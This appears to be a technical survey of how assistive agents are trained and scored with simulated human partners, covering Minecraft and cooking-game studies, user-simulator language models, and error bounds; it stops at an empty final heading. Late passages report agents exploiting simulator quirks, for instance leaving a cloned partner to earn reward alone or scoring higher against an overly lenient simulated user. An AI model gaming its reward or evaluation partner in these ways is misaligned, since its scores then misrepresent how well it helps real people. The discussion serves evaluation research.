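# Simulated human partners and real users in the evaluation of assistive agents

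## What is measured when an agent helps a person

An assistive agent is a program or robot that succeeds only to the extent that it helps a person reach their own goal. Examples include a robot arm that steadies a spoon, a chatbot that changes a flight booking, and a computer-controlled cook that shares a kitchen with a human player in a video game. Developers rarely have enough people to train and test such agents, so they do most of this work with a simulated human, a program that plays the person's part. They then report how well the agent did with that program, usually hoping it will do about as well with people. Sometimes it does, but how often depends a good deal on which result they expect to hold with people.

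### One score for two players

Much of the theory treats helping as a cooperative game between two players. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) set out a version that researchers still use and now usually call an assistance game. In it, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so no one has to program in either behavior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts from nearly the same setup.

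Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the score of such a game, the joint return, as

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ], with t running from 1 to T.

Here πᴴ is the human's policy, which gives the probability of each action the person might take in each situation, and πᴿ is the agent's policy. The goal is θ. In the test, set in the building game Minecraft, θ is a house blueprint that only the person can see. At step t the world is in state sₜ (the blocks standing so far), the person takes action aₜᴴ and the agent takes action aₜᴿ. The pair's reward R is one point for each block they correctly place or remove, minus one for each mistake. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.95, the value used in training, a point earned twenty steps later counts as about 0.36 of a point now. Σ adds up the rewards over all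 T steps, and E averages over houses, starting positions and any randomness in the two players' behavior.

J depends on both the agent's policy and the human's, so an agent has no score of its own. For a fixed human policy, the agent policy that scores highest is called a best response, but a best response to one partner may be a poor response to another. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent chooses left or right, and then its partner chooses. Left leads to 8 points if the partner plays well, so an agent that expects perfect play goes left. If the partner makes a mistake, the pair gets 1 point, the worst result in the game. In a competitive game, the same kind of mistake by an opponent would have raised the agent's score. This is one reason why we learn little about helping from agents that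 became champions at Go by playing against themselves.

An agent's score can change with the model that simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same customer-service agent through the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, a standard test in which a language model plays the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

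Treating πᴴ as fixed is also a simplification. Carroll and colleagues observed participants learning an agent's habits during a game and working around them, which their simulated human could not do. πᴴ stands for a collection of different policies, many of which change during the test.

### Why a program takes the person's place

The most obvious reason to simulate the human is that training requires millions of human moves. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel copies of the game. The human has to move at every one of those roughly 8.2 million steps. A person making one move a second would need about 2,300 hours, and the team trained an assistant for each of eight candidate simulated humans. Their simulator also runs about a hundred times as fast as Minecraft. They ran 1,000 games per assistant for the comparison with simulated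 people, while their human study had 16 participants, each paid $20.

Simulated users make evaluations easier to repeat, which matters about as much as saving money. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that recruiting real users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat. A simulated user can present every agent with the same goals from the same starting point, and another laboratory can run the same test a year later. Simulation is also safer, since an agent early in training behaves unpredictably. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) lists safety among the advantages of simulation even for chatbots, and the case is stronger for a machine that can physically injure someone.

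Another, less discussed convenience of simulated people is that their goals are written down, so anyone can compute the score. Real people's goals are not written down, so human studies often assign them. The Minecraft participants built from a see-through blueprint, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people who acted out written instructions. A score from such a study comes much closer to what one wants to know, but it still measures help toward an assigned goal.

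### Training partner, test partner, judge

A simulator may have three jobs. As a training partner, it supplies the behavior that the agent learns to fit. As a test partner, it supplies the behavior that the agent is scored on handling. As a judge, it rates how good the help was. A weak training partner produces a worse agent, even if the agent is later measured accurately. A weak test partner makes the score inaccurate, even if the agent is good, and a weak judge can misgrade a conversation that was realistic throughout.

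Suh and colleagues used separate models to simulate the user and to grade the assistant. In one arm of their experiment, the simulated user was a language model prompted to play that role while the assistant trained. The two grading models could see the user's underlying intent, which the assistant could not. Afterwards, 283 people compared the resulting assistants. The assistant's reward with its simulated user had risen, but people preferred it to the untrained version in only 50.6% of comparisons (±4.2 points), which is no different from chance. With the same graders and grading scheme, an assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of the time against the untrained version. This suggests that the weak result came from the prompted simulated user rather than the grading.

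It is an easy mistake to use the same program as both training partner and test partner. The agent can then score well by having learned that program's quirks. Carroll and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their recordings of human play in two, then building the training partner from one half and the test partner from the other. This helps only partly because, as they say, the two programs probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

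The judge need not be a language model. In the Minecraft task, it is a count of blocks. A language model used as a judge needs its own check, because a model may be better at playing a user than at grading for one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that their participants had rated. The model gave much higher ratings than the participants for how human the agent seemed and whether one would want to use it again, and slightly lower ratings for whether the task got done. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests candidate raters separately from simulated users, and checks among other things whether each rater favors its own assistant's output. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead trains a single model both to write the user's next message and to rate the assistant's last answer from 1 to 5. This is reasonable to try, but the model's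 accuracy at each job still has to be established.

### Inferring the goal or following commands

Researchers have long compared three kinds of assistant. An agent that infers goals estimates what the person wants, revises that estimate as the person acts and speaks, and helps with whatever goal seems likely. A command follower waits for an instruction and carries it out as worded. An imitator copies what people did in recorded situations, without separately estimating the person's goal.

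*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) tests an assistant that infers a person's goal from her movements as well as her instructions. In a maze of locked doors and gems, someone asks for a red key, and there are three. A literal assistant fetches one of them, perhaps the nearest. The goal-inferring assistant works out which gem she is heading for and fetches the key that gets her there. Over 30 such puzzles, plans with the literal assistants were about one and a half times as long. However, the person being helped was simulated by a program that planned its moves jointly with the assistant, much as people are assumed to in the inference method. The study also had 100 human participants, but they only looked at puzzles and said how the assistant should help, without working with it themselves.

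How often a simulated person makes mistakes affects how quickly an agent can infer their goal. If the simulated person walks toward one of two equally likely goals and never takes a wrong step, a single step reveals the goal. If they step the right way only 60% of the time, even three steps toward the same goal make it only 77% likely to be the right one. Testing with a partner who never makes mistakes therefore gives a goal-inferring agent an advantage it will not have with distracted or hesitant people.

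Perfect rationality can also remove the benefit of inferring a person's goals, if the person gives orders instead of acting. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyze a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or not. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. When each order is already the best one, inferring the goal behind it can't improve on obeying. When the human makes mistakes, the robot can do better by combining evidence from many orders. More mistakes make its eventual advantage over obedience larger but slower to appear, since bad orders are also bad evidence. And if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, inference can do worse than obedience. So a researcher comparing the same two methods could find that goal inference ties with, beats or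 loses to obedience, depending on how error-prone the simulated human is, how long the test runs and whether the robot's model includes everything the human cares about.

If a simulated person always states the full goal, the assistant has nothing to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed only one instruction per maze puzzle because "more information would render goal inference trivial". That rule is sensible for a test of inference, but it means the designers decided how much the assistant had to guess, rather than basing it on observed speakers. Language models playing users tend to say too much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulated customers who open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, whereas a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. An agent that only follows explicit instructions will appear to perform well with these simulated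 customers.

### Level, difference and order

Suppose a goal-inferring agent beats a command follower in simulation. At least three separate claims about real people might follow.

- **Level:** an agent's score with simulated people is close to its score with real ones.
- **Difference:** the gap between two agents' scores is about the same size with both.
- **Order:** the agent that wins with simulated people also wins with real ones.

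If the level carries over from simulated to real users for both agents, so does the difference between them, and if a clear difference carries over, so does the order. The reverse does not hold. Which claim one needs depends on the decision. An airline that wants to know whether an agent is fit to handle refunds needs the level. A team deciding whether goal inference is worth the extra computation needs the difference. Someone choosing which of two agents to ship needs only the order if both cost the same.

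The table below uses invented scores for the percentage of tasks in which the person reached the goal. The scores with simulated partners differ from those with real users, but the agents rank in the same order.

| Invented example 1 | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that infers the goal | 80% | 62% |
| Agent that follows commands | 70% | 56% |
| Difference (points) | +10 | +6 |

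Both agents do much worse with people than with simulated partners, and the gap between them shrinks, but the goal-inferring agent is still better. In the next table, which is also invented, the ranking from simulation does not hold with people.

| Invented example 2 | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that infers the goal | 80% | 54% |
| Agent that follows commands | 70% | 60% |
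| Difference (points) | +10 | −6 |

Perhaps the real people here wandered about, the agent guessed wrong, and they spent their time undoing its help. This would be a reversal, which requires the simulated results to be more misleading about one agent than about the other. The simulated columns of the two tables are identical, so a developer could not find out which table matches her situation by running more simulated trials with the same program.

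An agent's success rate with simulated users can differ from its rate with real people. On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that their agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with some simulated customers. The two averages can also be close because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Seshadri and colleagues picked 18 tasks so that success with simulated users averaged 50%, and the agent's success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2%. But on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

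In the cooking game of Carroll and colleagues, simulated partners and real players ranked agents in the same order. Agents trained with a model of human play beat agents trained with copies of themselves, though the advantage was weaker with the 60 real players. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat agreement on the ranking of agents as a separate test from how closely a simulated user resembles a real one. Of the six simulators they compared, the one that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users. When they told a simulated user to go easy on one agent, the agents' scores and ranks shifted, but none of the four existing methods they tried for checking simulated users detected the leniency.

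## How simulated people are built

The mistakes a simulated human makes depend largely on the information and tools its builders had. Some builders know the person's goal but have no recordings of people pursuing it, while others have recordings but only a rough idea of what those people wanted. Builders who use a language model start with a program that already writes fluently and have to make it behave like a customer or a student.

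### Rules, planners and noisy choice

A scripted human follows hand-written rules or a planner. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes early dialogue simulators in which the program held a user's goal and an agenda of things still to do, which determined its next move. Such a program takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, but it can do only what its author thought of.

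A planner needs less writing. Its inputs are the rules of the environment and a reward function that says what the person wants. It searches for the actions that earn the most reward and outputs the next one. The usual trouble is that it plays too well, so researchers add mistakes. The most common way to do this is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are more likely but no option is impossible:

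P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b))

U(a) is the value of option a, and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β sets how rational the simulated person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Suppose three routes to work take 20, 21 and 23 minutes, and each minute lowers a route's value by one point. At β = 1 the simulated commuter takes the fastest route 71% of the time, the second 26% and the slowest 4%. At β = 3 the commuter takes the fastest route 95% of the time.

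A program can estimate β from a person's choices. If someone chooses between the first two routes on ten days and takes the faster one on eight, the value that makes those choices most probable is ln 4, or about 1.4. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, use this kind of estimate during play. Their agent beat the previous best result in the cooking game by 37.6%, though its partner was a cloned model and not a person. Because β is a single number, a few observed actions are enough to estimate it. But it describes only how bad a person's mistakes tend to be, and two people with the same β may make different ones.

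People also repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter who takes a slower route four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the commuter's goal still predicts the fastest route on day five, because it treats each day's error as independent. When they tested such a model on recordings of people playing the cooking game in three kitchens, it predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing. An agent trained by self-play, with copies of itself as partners, also did no better than random guessing.

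Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies, which are in effect sets of habits, instead of single choices: P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. When the commuter takes the slower route, every policy that favors it becomes more probable, so the model gives that route a higher probability next time. With less than three minutes of observation per player, this model predicted the cooking-game players nearly as well as one trained on human recordings. It must be given the reward, and it still assumes people are fairly close to optimal.

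Stopping an agent's self-play training early is a quick way to simulate a beginner, but its weaknesses differ from those of a person new to the game. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, tried this in the cooking game and found that half-trained agents behave quite differently from less skilled people.

### Copying recorded actions

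Behavior cloning needs no theory of what people want. Its input is a set of recordings, each a list of situations and the actions people took in them. A program, usually a neural network, learns to output a probability for every possible action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where aᵢ is the action a person took in situation sᵢ and N is the number of recorded actions. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to what the person did. If players in some situation went left seven times out of ten, the model does best by giving "left" a probability of 70%.

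Errors compound when a clone acts for itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a clone's actions determine what it sees next, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same source. A small mistake puts the clone in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. A clone that strayed from human behavior on only 1% of steps would have a 98% chance of straying at least once in 400 steps, the length of a test game in the cooking study.

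Some clones get stuck. Carroll and colleagues saw their cloned cooks keep repeating one action, such as walking into each other. If the action changes nothing, a model without memory gets the same input at the next step and will probably repeat the action. They added a rule that made the clone act at random after it had stayed in the same position for three steps. They also suggest a more thorough fix, which they did not try, in which researchers keep recording people with the latest version of the agent and retrain the clone on those games.

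A clone that looks only at the present situation also blends people together. Suppose half the players always walk clockwise around a counter and half always walk the other way. The clone learns a 50% chance of each direction at every step, so it may keep turning back, which neither group does. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, try to fix this by having the model generate a kind of inner speech, which summarizes what it is trying to do. The model updates this summary at fixed intervals from its recent history and chooses actions that fit it. In the cooking game, these agents earned more with cloned human proxies than other cloned agents did. This is encouraging, but the proxies are clones too, so they share the weakness of that method.

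### Imitation with search

Planners tend to be too good and clones too clumsy, so it is natural to combine them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL. It takes a cloned policy π_BC and a reward function, and looks for the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − λ · D(π ‖ π_BC).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ is the price of departing from the clone. For a single choice among options of known value, the solution is

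π(a) ∝ π_BC(a) · exp(U(a)/λ).

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that each option is also weighted by the probability the clone assigns it. If the clone assigns every option the same probability, the result is plain Boltzmann choice. A very large λ nearly reproduces the clone's behavior, and a λ near zero gives a reward maximizer.

Suppose a clone has a 60% chance of standing still and a 40% chance of placing a block worth one point. At λ = 1, the combined model places the block 64% of the time, and at λ = 0.2, 99% of the time. Over a longer task the model has to look ahead, so it simulates sequences of moves with a tree search that favors moves the clone is likely to make.

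In chess, Jacob and colleagues added search to a model trained to imitate players rated around 1900. The model then predicted 54.3% of those players' moves, up from 53.2%, and played much better. In Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, search did not improve prediction, but one search setting scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation model alone while predicting people equally well. Search seems to recover some of the human planning that imitation misses.

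### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated humans for their Minecraft house-building game, so these approaches can be compared on one task. Two maximize reward. One uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational, and the other uses AlphaZero, the method behind champion Go and chess programs. Three are clones, one trained on recordings of people building alone, one on recordings of people building with an assistant, and one on both. The last three each add piKL search to a different clone.

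The table gives each model's cross-entropy on real people's actions, where lower is better, and the average percentage of the house it completed when building alone. The bottom row gives the pace of human subjects.

| Simulated human | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
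| Reward maximizer (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo recordings | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted recordings | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo recordings | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted recordings | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 42% | 74% | 92% |
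| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the cross-entropy uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 1.89 means that the best clone typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%, which is good in a game with over 20,000 possible actions. The PPO model typically gave it a probability of about one in 200,000, which is worse than giving every action equal probability.

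The reward maximizers also had the house nearly finished after five minutes, when people were less than halfway. Their reward counts correct blocks and gives no credit for stopping to study the blueprint. For the AlphaZero version, the team also subtracted points for standing still, to get training started. The clones were too slow and had built only 13% to 18% by then. The piKL model trained on all the recordings had built 44%, compared with 42% for people.

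This match is partly a result of tuning. A setting called c_PUCT controls how closely the search sticks to the clone. After five minutes, the model had built 60% of the house with c_PUCT at 10, 44% at 30, and 36% at 50. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 because it predicted fairly well and closely matched the human pace. The table therefore shows that piKL can reproduce people's pace once someone has measured it, but not that it would have predicted that pace in advance.

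The clones were also trained on only 18 episodes from five people, one of whom had never played Minecraft. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half a single experienced player acted as the assistant. The recordings therefore show how a few people responded to one skilled human helper. An AI assistant in training does many things that this helper never did, so the clones are used in situations that differ from those in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. The piKL models have a further limitation because they plan as though the assistant will do nothing.

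### One action and a whole episode

The clone trained on all the recordings predicts people's actions slightly better than the matching piKL model, yet it builds far more slowly than people do. Both results are possible because the model's errors can accumulate only in the test of pace. To measure cross-entropy, researchers have the model predict the next action in situations that a person reached, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the situations that follow. To measure pace, they let the model play, and its mistakes change the situations it faces later.

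A clone can get worse at predicting a person's actions while getting closer to the pace at which people build. When Laidlaw and colleagues left the person's previous action out of the clone's inputs, its predictions got considerably worse, with cross-entropy rising from 1.89 to 2.40, but it built slightly faster, which brought it a little closer to the human pace.

Neither test is enough to show that a simulated human is good for training an assistant. An assistant that infers goals depends on the order in which someone places blocks, and a simulated person could finish 42% of the house in five minutes, as people do, but build it in a different order, such as starting with the roof. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with the piKL models performed best, and those trained with the reward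 maximizers performed worst. This test is more relevant, but it still uses only simulated people. The team then trained the assistant for its human study with the piKL model built from all the recordings.

A fixed model also cannot learn as people do. The players who worked around an agent's habits in the cooking game had noticed, for instance, that it always delivered soup by the same route. The cloned cook's actions depended only on the current state of the kitchen, so it could not learn such patterns. The Minecraft clones do have a memory of the episode, which improves their predictions. They can use it to infer, for example, whether they are imitating a fast builder or a slow one. But training fixed how they respond to what they remember, and nobody in the 18 episodes had to get used to an AI assistant's habits, so the clones had no examples of this to copy. Laidlaw and Dragan's model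 learns about a person as it observes them, but it assumes that the person's habits stay the same.

### Language models told to play a user

The simulated human in a conversation is usually a role-playing user, a general language model that receives a hidden instruction such as "you want to return a lamp". In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit that uses more detailed instructions. For each conversation, they write the user's profile (background, preferences and personality), goal, and knowledge, such as a store's policies. A template turns these into the prompt.

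The simulated user can also click and type on the web page, or call software tools that look up an order or try to start an exam. Some of these tools are mock-ups. The one for rescheduling an exam picks a random outcome, such as a missing button or no free slots, so that the user has a realistic problem to report. At each step, the simulated user reads the page, decides whether to call a tool first, and then takes one action on the page, such as sending a message. It continues until it ends the conversation or runs out of turns.

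Two graduate students rated 300 of these conversations, half with a shopping agent and half with an education agent, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4 playing the user. They scored human-likeness as 1 (clearly artificial), 2 (somewhat human-like with occasional awkwardness) or 3 (indistinguishable from a real user), and average scores ranged from 1.92 to 2.26. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Simulated users with access to both the web page and the tools scored highest for both agents, but they led the lowest-scoring version by only 0.12 and 0.16 points. Each average covers 50 conversations, so gaps this small could easily be chance.

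The toolkit's automatic realism scores are much higher than the human ratings. A language model judged the education agent's simulated users, in the version with both kinds of access, to be consistent with their goals 100% of the time. Human raters gave the same version 2.38 out of 3 for goal consistency. The automatic score measures whether a simulated user followed its instructions, which is possible without resembling a real person.

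In a separate test, four graduate students read only the user's side of 300 conversations, a quarter of them from real customers, and guessed whether a human or a bot had written it. The simulated user with both tool and web-page access was 18.7% more likely to pass for human than the tools-only version and 6.3% more likely than the web-page version. The test is a useful check on style, but natural-sounding messages may still contain things a customer would not think to mention. One simulated shopper, limited to the web page, had to go through its login and account pages to find an order number. It then volunteered account details, and the agent completed the return. When a user with tool access gave only the order number, the agent failed to find the order and did not ask for other details that might have helped, a fault that the first shopper's oversharing had hidden.

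Naous and colleagues attribute several such failures to these models' training as assistants. In one of their tests, the simulated user has asked a quiz question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, tried to answer instead of staying in the user role in about 61% of cases. It also scored only 1.4 out of 100 on ending conversations where real users had ended them, a measure that penalizes both missed and premature endings. A stronger assistant was not necessarily a better simulated user. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o on three of six tests, including both of these, and worse on the other three. Both models are old now, but the middling ratings for users played by gpt-5.4 suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

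### Language models trained on users' messages

A fine-tuned user model is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. Naous and colleagues started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept 384,336 of them after removing near-duplicates. GPT-4o summarized what each user wanted in general terms. The team then reversed the usual training setup by training the model to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to produce a marker when the user had left.

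The summary given to the model that simulates the person has to be vague. In early trials, a model that received all the details just repeated them, while a model with no summary was impossible to steer toward a task. Starting from a language model that had not yet been trained as an assistant also helped.

This is behavior cloning with messages in place of moves. The main test is also the same, though language researchers usually report it as perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. On conversations from another collection, the larger of the team's two models reached a perplexity of 7.4, which is about the uncertainty of choosing each word or word fragment from seven equally likely ones. The best model the team did not train scored 20.8. The team's model also stayed in the user's role 94% of the time in the quiz test and scored 63.5 out of 100 on ending conversations. A detector of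 AI-written text rated its messages 80% likely, on average, to be human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and at most 3% for those of prompted assistants.

These figures describe messages, and it is harder to establish how well the model plays a user through a whole task. In simulated conversations about 65 math and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% with the fine-tuned user and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, since their simulated user rephrases its requests and reveals them at varying speeds, but no real people attempted the tasks for comparison. The fine-tuned user also made demands that were not in the original task far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Some were harmless, such as asking for an example of the expected output. Others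 changed the task, for instance by forbidding standard functions that the assistant would normally use. Part of the 17-point drop may therefore have occurred because the added demands made some tasks harder.

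## How an error in the simulated person becomes an error in the score

Each action in a task changes the situations that follow, so small errors in a simulated person's behavior at each step can make an agent's score badly wrong. How wrong the score can get depends on how long the task lasts and how easily the agent and the simulated person can recover from a mistake. Even a large error may not matter when comparing two agents if it is the same for both.

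### A bound on the error

Suppose that in every situation the total variation distance between the simulated person's action probabilities and the real person's is at most e. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same set of actions. If the real person turns left 70% of the time and the simulated person 69%, and both otherwise turn right, the distance is 0.01. The same agent works with each person on a task of T steps, each worth between 0 and R points.

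To bound the difference in score, start with a game in which the simulated person acts at every step. Let the real person take over for the last step only, then for the last two, and so on until the real person plays the whole game. Each change replaces the player at one step. At step t, this shifts at most a fraction e of the probability from some actions to others, and the reward from that step to the end is somewhere between 0 and R(T − t + 1). The expected score therefore moves by at most e·R·(T − t + 1). Adding these amounts over all T steps gives

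|score with the real person − score with the simulated person| ≤ e · R · T(T + 1)/2.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. The error can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps where something can go wrong, and each mistake can lose more reward.

Games in the cooking study last 400 steps. With e = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × R × 80,200, or 802R. But scores can only range from 0 to 400R, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible error in the score.

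*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that part of the excess is double counting. The standard derivation counts the 1% disagreement again at every step, even in games that have already diverged because of an earlier disagreement. We can avoid this by comparing two games, one with the real person and one with the simulated person, that stay identical until the two people first act differently. The games are still identical after t steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵗ, and their rewards can differ only after they diverge. For 400 steps and e = 0.01, this lowers the bound to 303R.

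That is still three quarters of the maximum, and no general bound can be tighter, because one wrong action can lead to a state that gives no reward and has no way out. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the maximum score would require e to be about 0.0005, or one action in 2,000. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train simulators, not from finer analysis of the gap.

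### Why real gaps can be small

In most tasks, a single mistake does little damage. A cook who turns the wrong way usually loses a step or two. If one changed action can alter the final score by at most u, each replacement in the derivation changes the score by at most e·u, and the total error is at most e·u·T. If a mistake loses at most three steps' worth of reward (u = 3R), the bound for the cooking game falls to 12R, or 3% of the maximum. Ross and colleagues prove a result of this form for imitators, provided that e describes the imitator's errors in the situations its own actions lead to.

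In some tasks, a simulated user's mistake is harder to correct. A simulated customer can supply a forgotten date in the next message, but may be unable to undo a purchase after confirming the wrong nonrefundable ticket. If the task is scored only as a pass or fail at the end, that one message can turn a pass into a fail.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes how fast a clone's shortfall can grow with the length of the task, T, when the number of recordings is fixed. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one model covers every step, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. But people's choices vary, and for such experts growth with T² is unavoidable in the worst case unless something like easy recovery holds. These results also assume that the model can represent the expert exactly and that the clone acts in the same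 environment as the expert did. A simulated person's environment includes the agent, so a clone made from recordings of people playing with each other has no such guarantee when it meets a new agent.

Many differences in behavior also have no effect on the score. Total variation still counts them, even a "please" that the agent ignores. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. If the gaps are similar within a given situation, e is around 0.3, which makes the general bound useless after a few turns. Yet of the 16 simulated users in the main comparison, GPT-4o came closest to reproducing the agent's success rates with people. Its average gap over groups of easier and harder tasks was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different batches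 of human participants.

Finally, errors can cancel, as they partly did between tasks in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. The bound, however, adds them as if they all moved the score in the same direction.

### When the wrong agent wins

Write S for an agent's score with simulated people, H for its score with real people, and b for the bias, so that H = S + b. A negative b means that the simulation flatters the agent. For agents A and B,

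H(A) − H(B) = [S(A) − S(B)] − [b(B) − b(A)].

The last bracket is the differential bias. If A leads in simulation, B leads with real users exactly when b(B) − b(A) is larger than A's simulated lead.

Suppose A scores 80% in simulation and B scores 70%. If real people are harder to help than the simulated users and both agents lose 18 points, their human scores are 62% and 52%. The simulation greatly overstated both scores, but A still leads by 10 points. In the earlier invented example, the leading agent lost 26 points and its rival lost 10. The differential bias was −10 − (−26) = 16 points, which exceeded the 10-point lead and reversed the ranking. Small biases can also reverse a small lead. If A leads by 2 points in simulation, then loses 4 points with real people while B loses 1, A falls 1 point behind.

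A bound on each agent's error also limits the differential bias to twice that bound, because the two errors may have opposite signs. In the forgiving version of the cooking game, each score is accurate to within 12R, so an agent that leads by more than 24R in simulation must also lead with people. The same doubling applies to training, where, as Lobel and Parr note, the best policy for an inaccurate model can fall short of the best policy for the real world by up to twice the bound.

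Bias can differ between agents even when the same program simulates the person, because each agent leads that person into different situations. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this explicit with a version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error over the situations a policy reaches in simulation, rather than the largest error in any situation. For example, a simulated cook may be accurate in a tidy kitchen but inaccurate in a blocked corridor. If only one agent blocks corridors, that inaccuracy affects only that agent's score.

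*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) shows that a judge is much more likely to rank two agents wrongly when their success rates are close. Simulated customers talked to 25 versions of customer-service agents, built from 14 language models, and a language model then judged the conversations. Overall, the judge's ranking closely matched the ranking by tasks completed, with a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates were well apart, the judge preferred the worse one less than 1% of the time. When they were within 10 points of each other, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs (31%, with a confidence interval of 12% to 50%). About half of this was probably noise, since the error rate fell to 14.8% when the judge's scores had to differ by more than chance before a pair counted. Both rankings came from conversations with simulated customers, so the experiment shows how a biased judge can affect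 close comparisons but does not measure bias in the customers.

### Training finds a partner's quirks

Since S = H − b, an agent can reach a high simulated score by helping people well or by finding behavior that the simulator overrates. Training rewards both. Suppose that 100 candidate policies would each succeed 60% of the time with real people, and that the simulator's error on each is random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest simulated score will score about 72.5% on average. A rival policy built without this simulator might succeed 65% of the time with both simulated and real people. The chosen policy would then lead the rival by 7.5 points in simulation but trail it by 5 points with real people.

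Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100 policies, and it finds such errors. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent cloned cook from the start, most of the agents never learned to cook well and left the clone to earn the reward alone. The team had to begin training with self-play to prevent this. They also built a planner that computed near-best moves for playing with one clone. When paired with a second clone, made from the other half of the recordings, the planner often got stuck in loops and earned little. This is an extreme case, because both clones always took their most likely action, which makes loops more common. The problem also appears in conversation. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a prompted simulated user, and it gained 20 points on a 100-point scale with that user but only 12 with a simulated user fine-tuned on real messages.

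### The test partner has the same flaws

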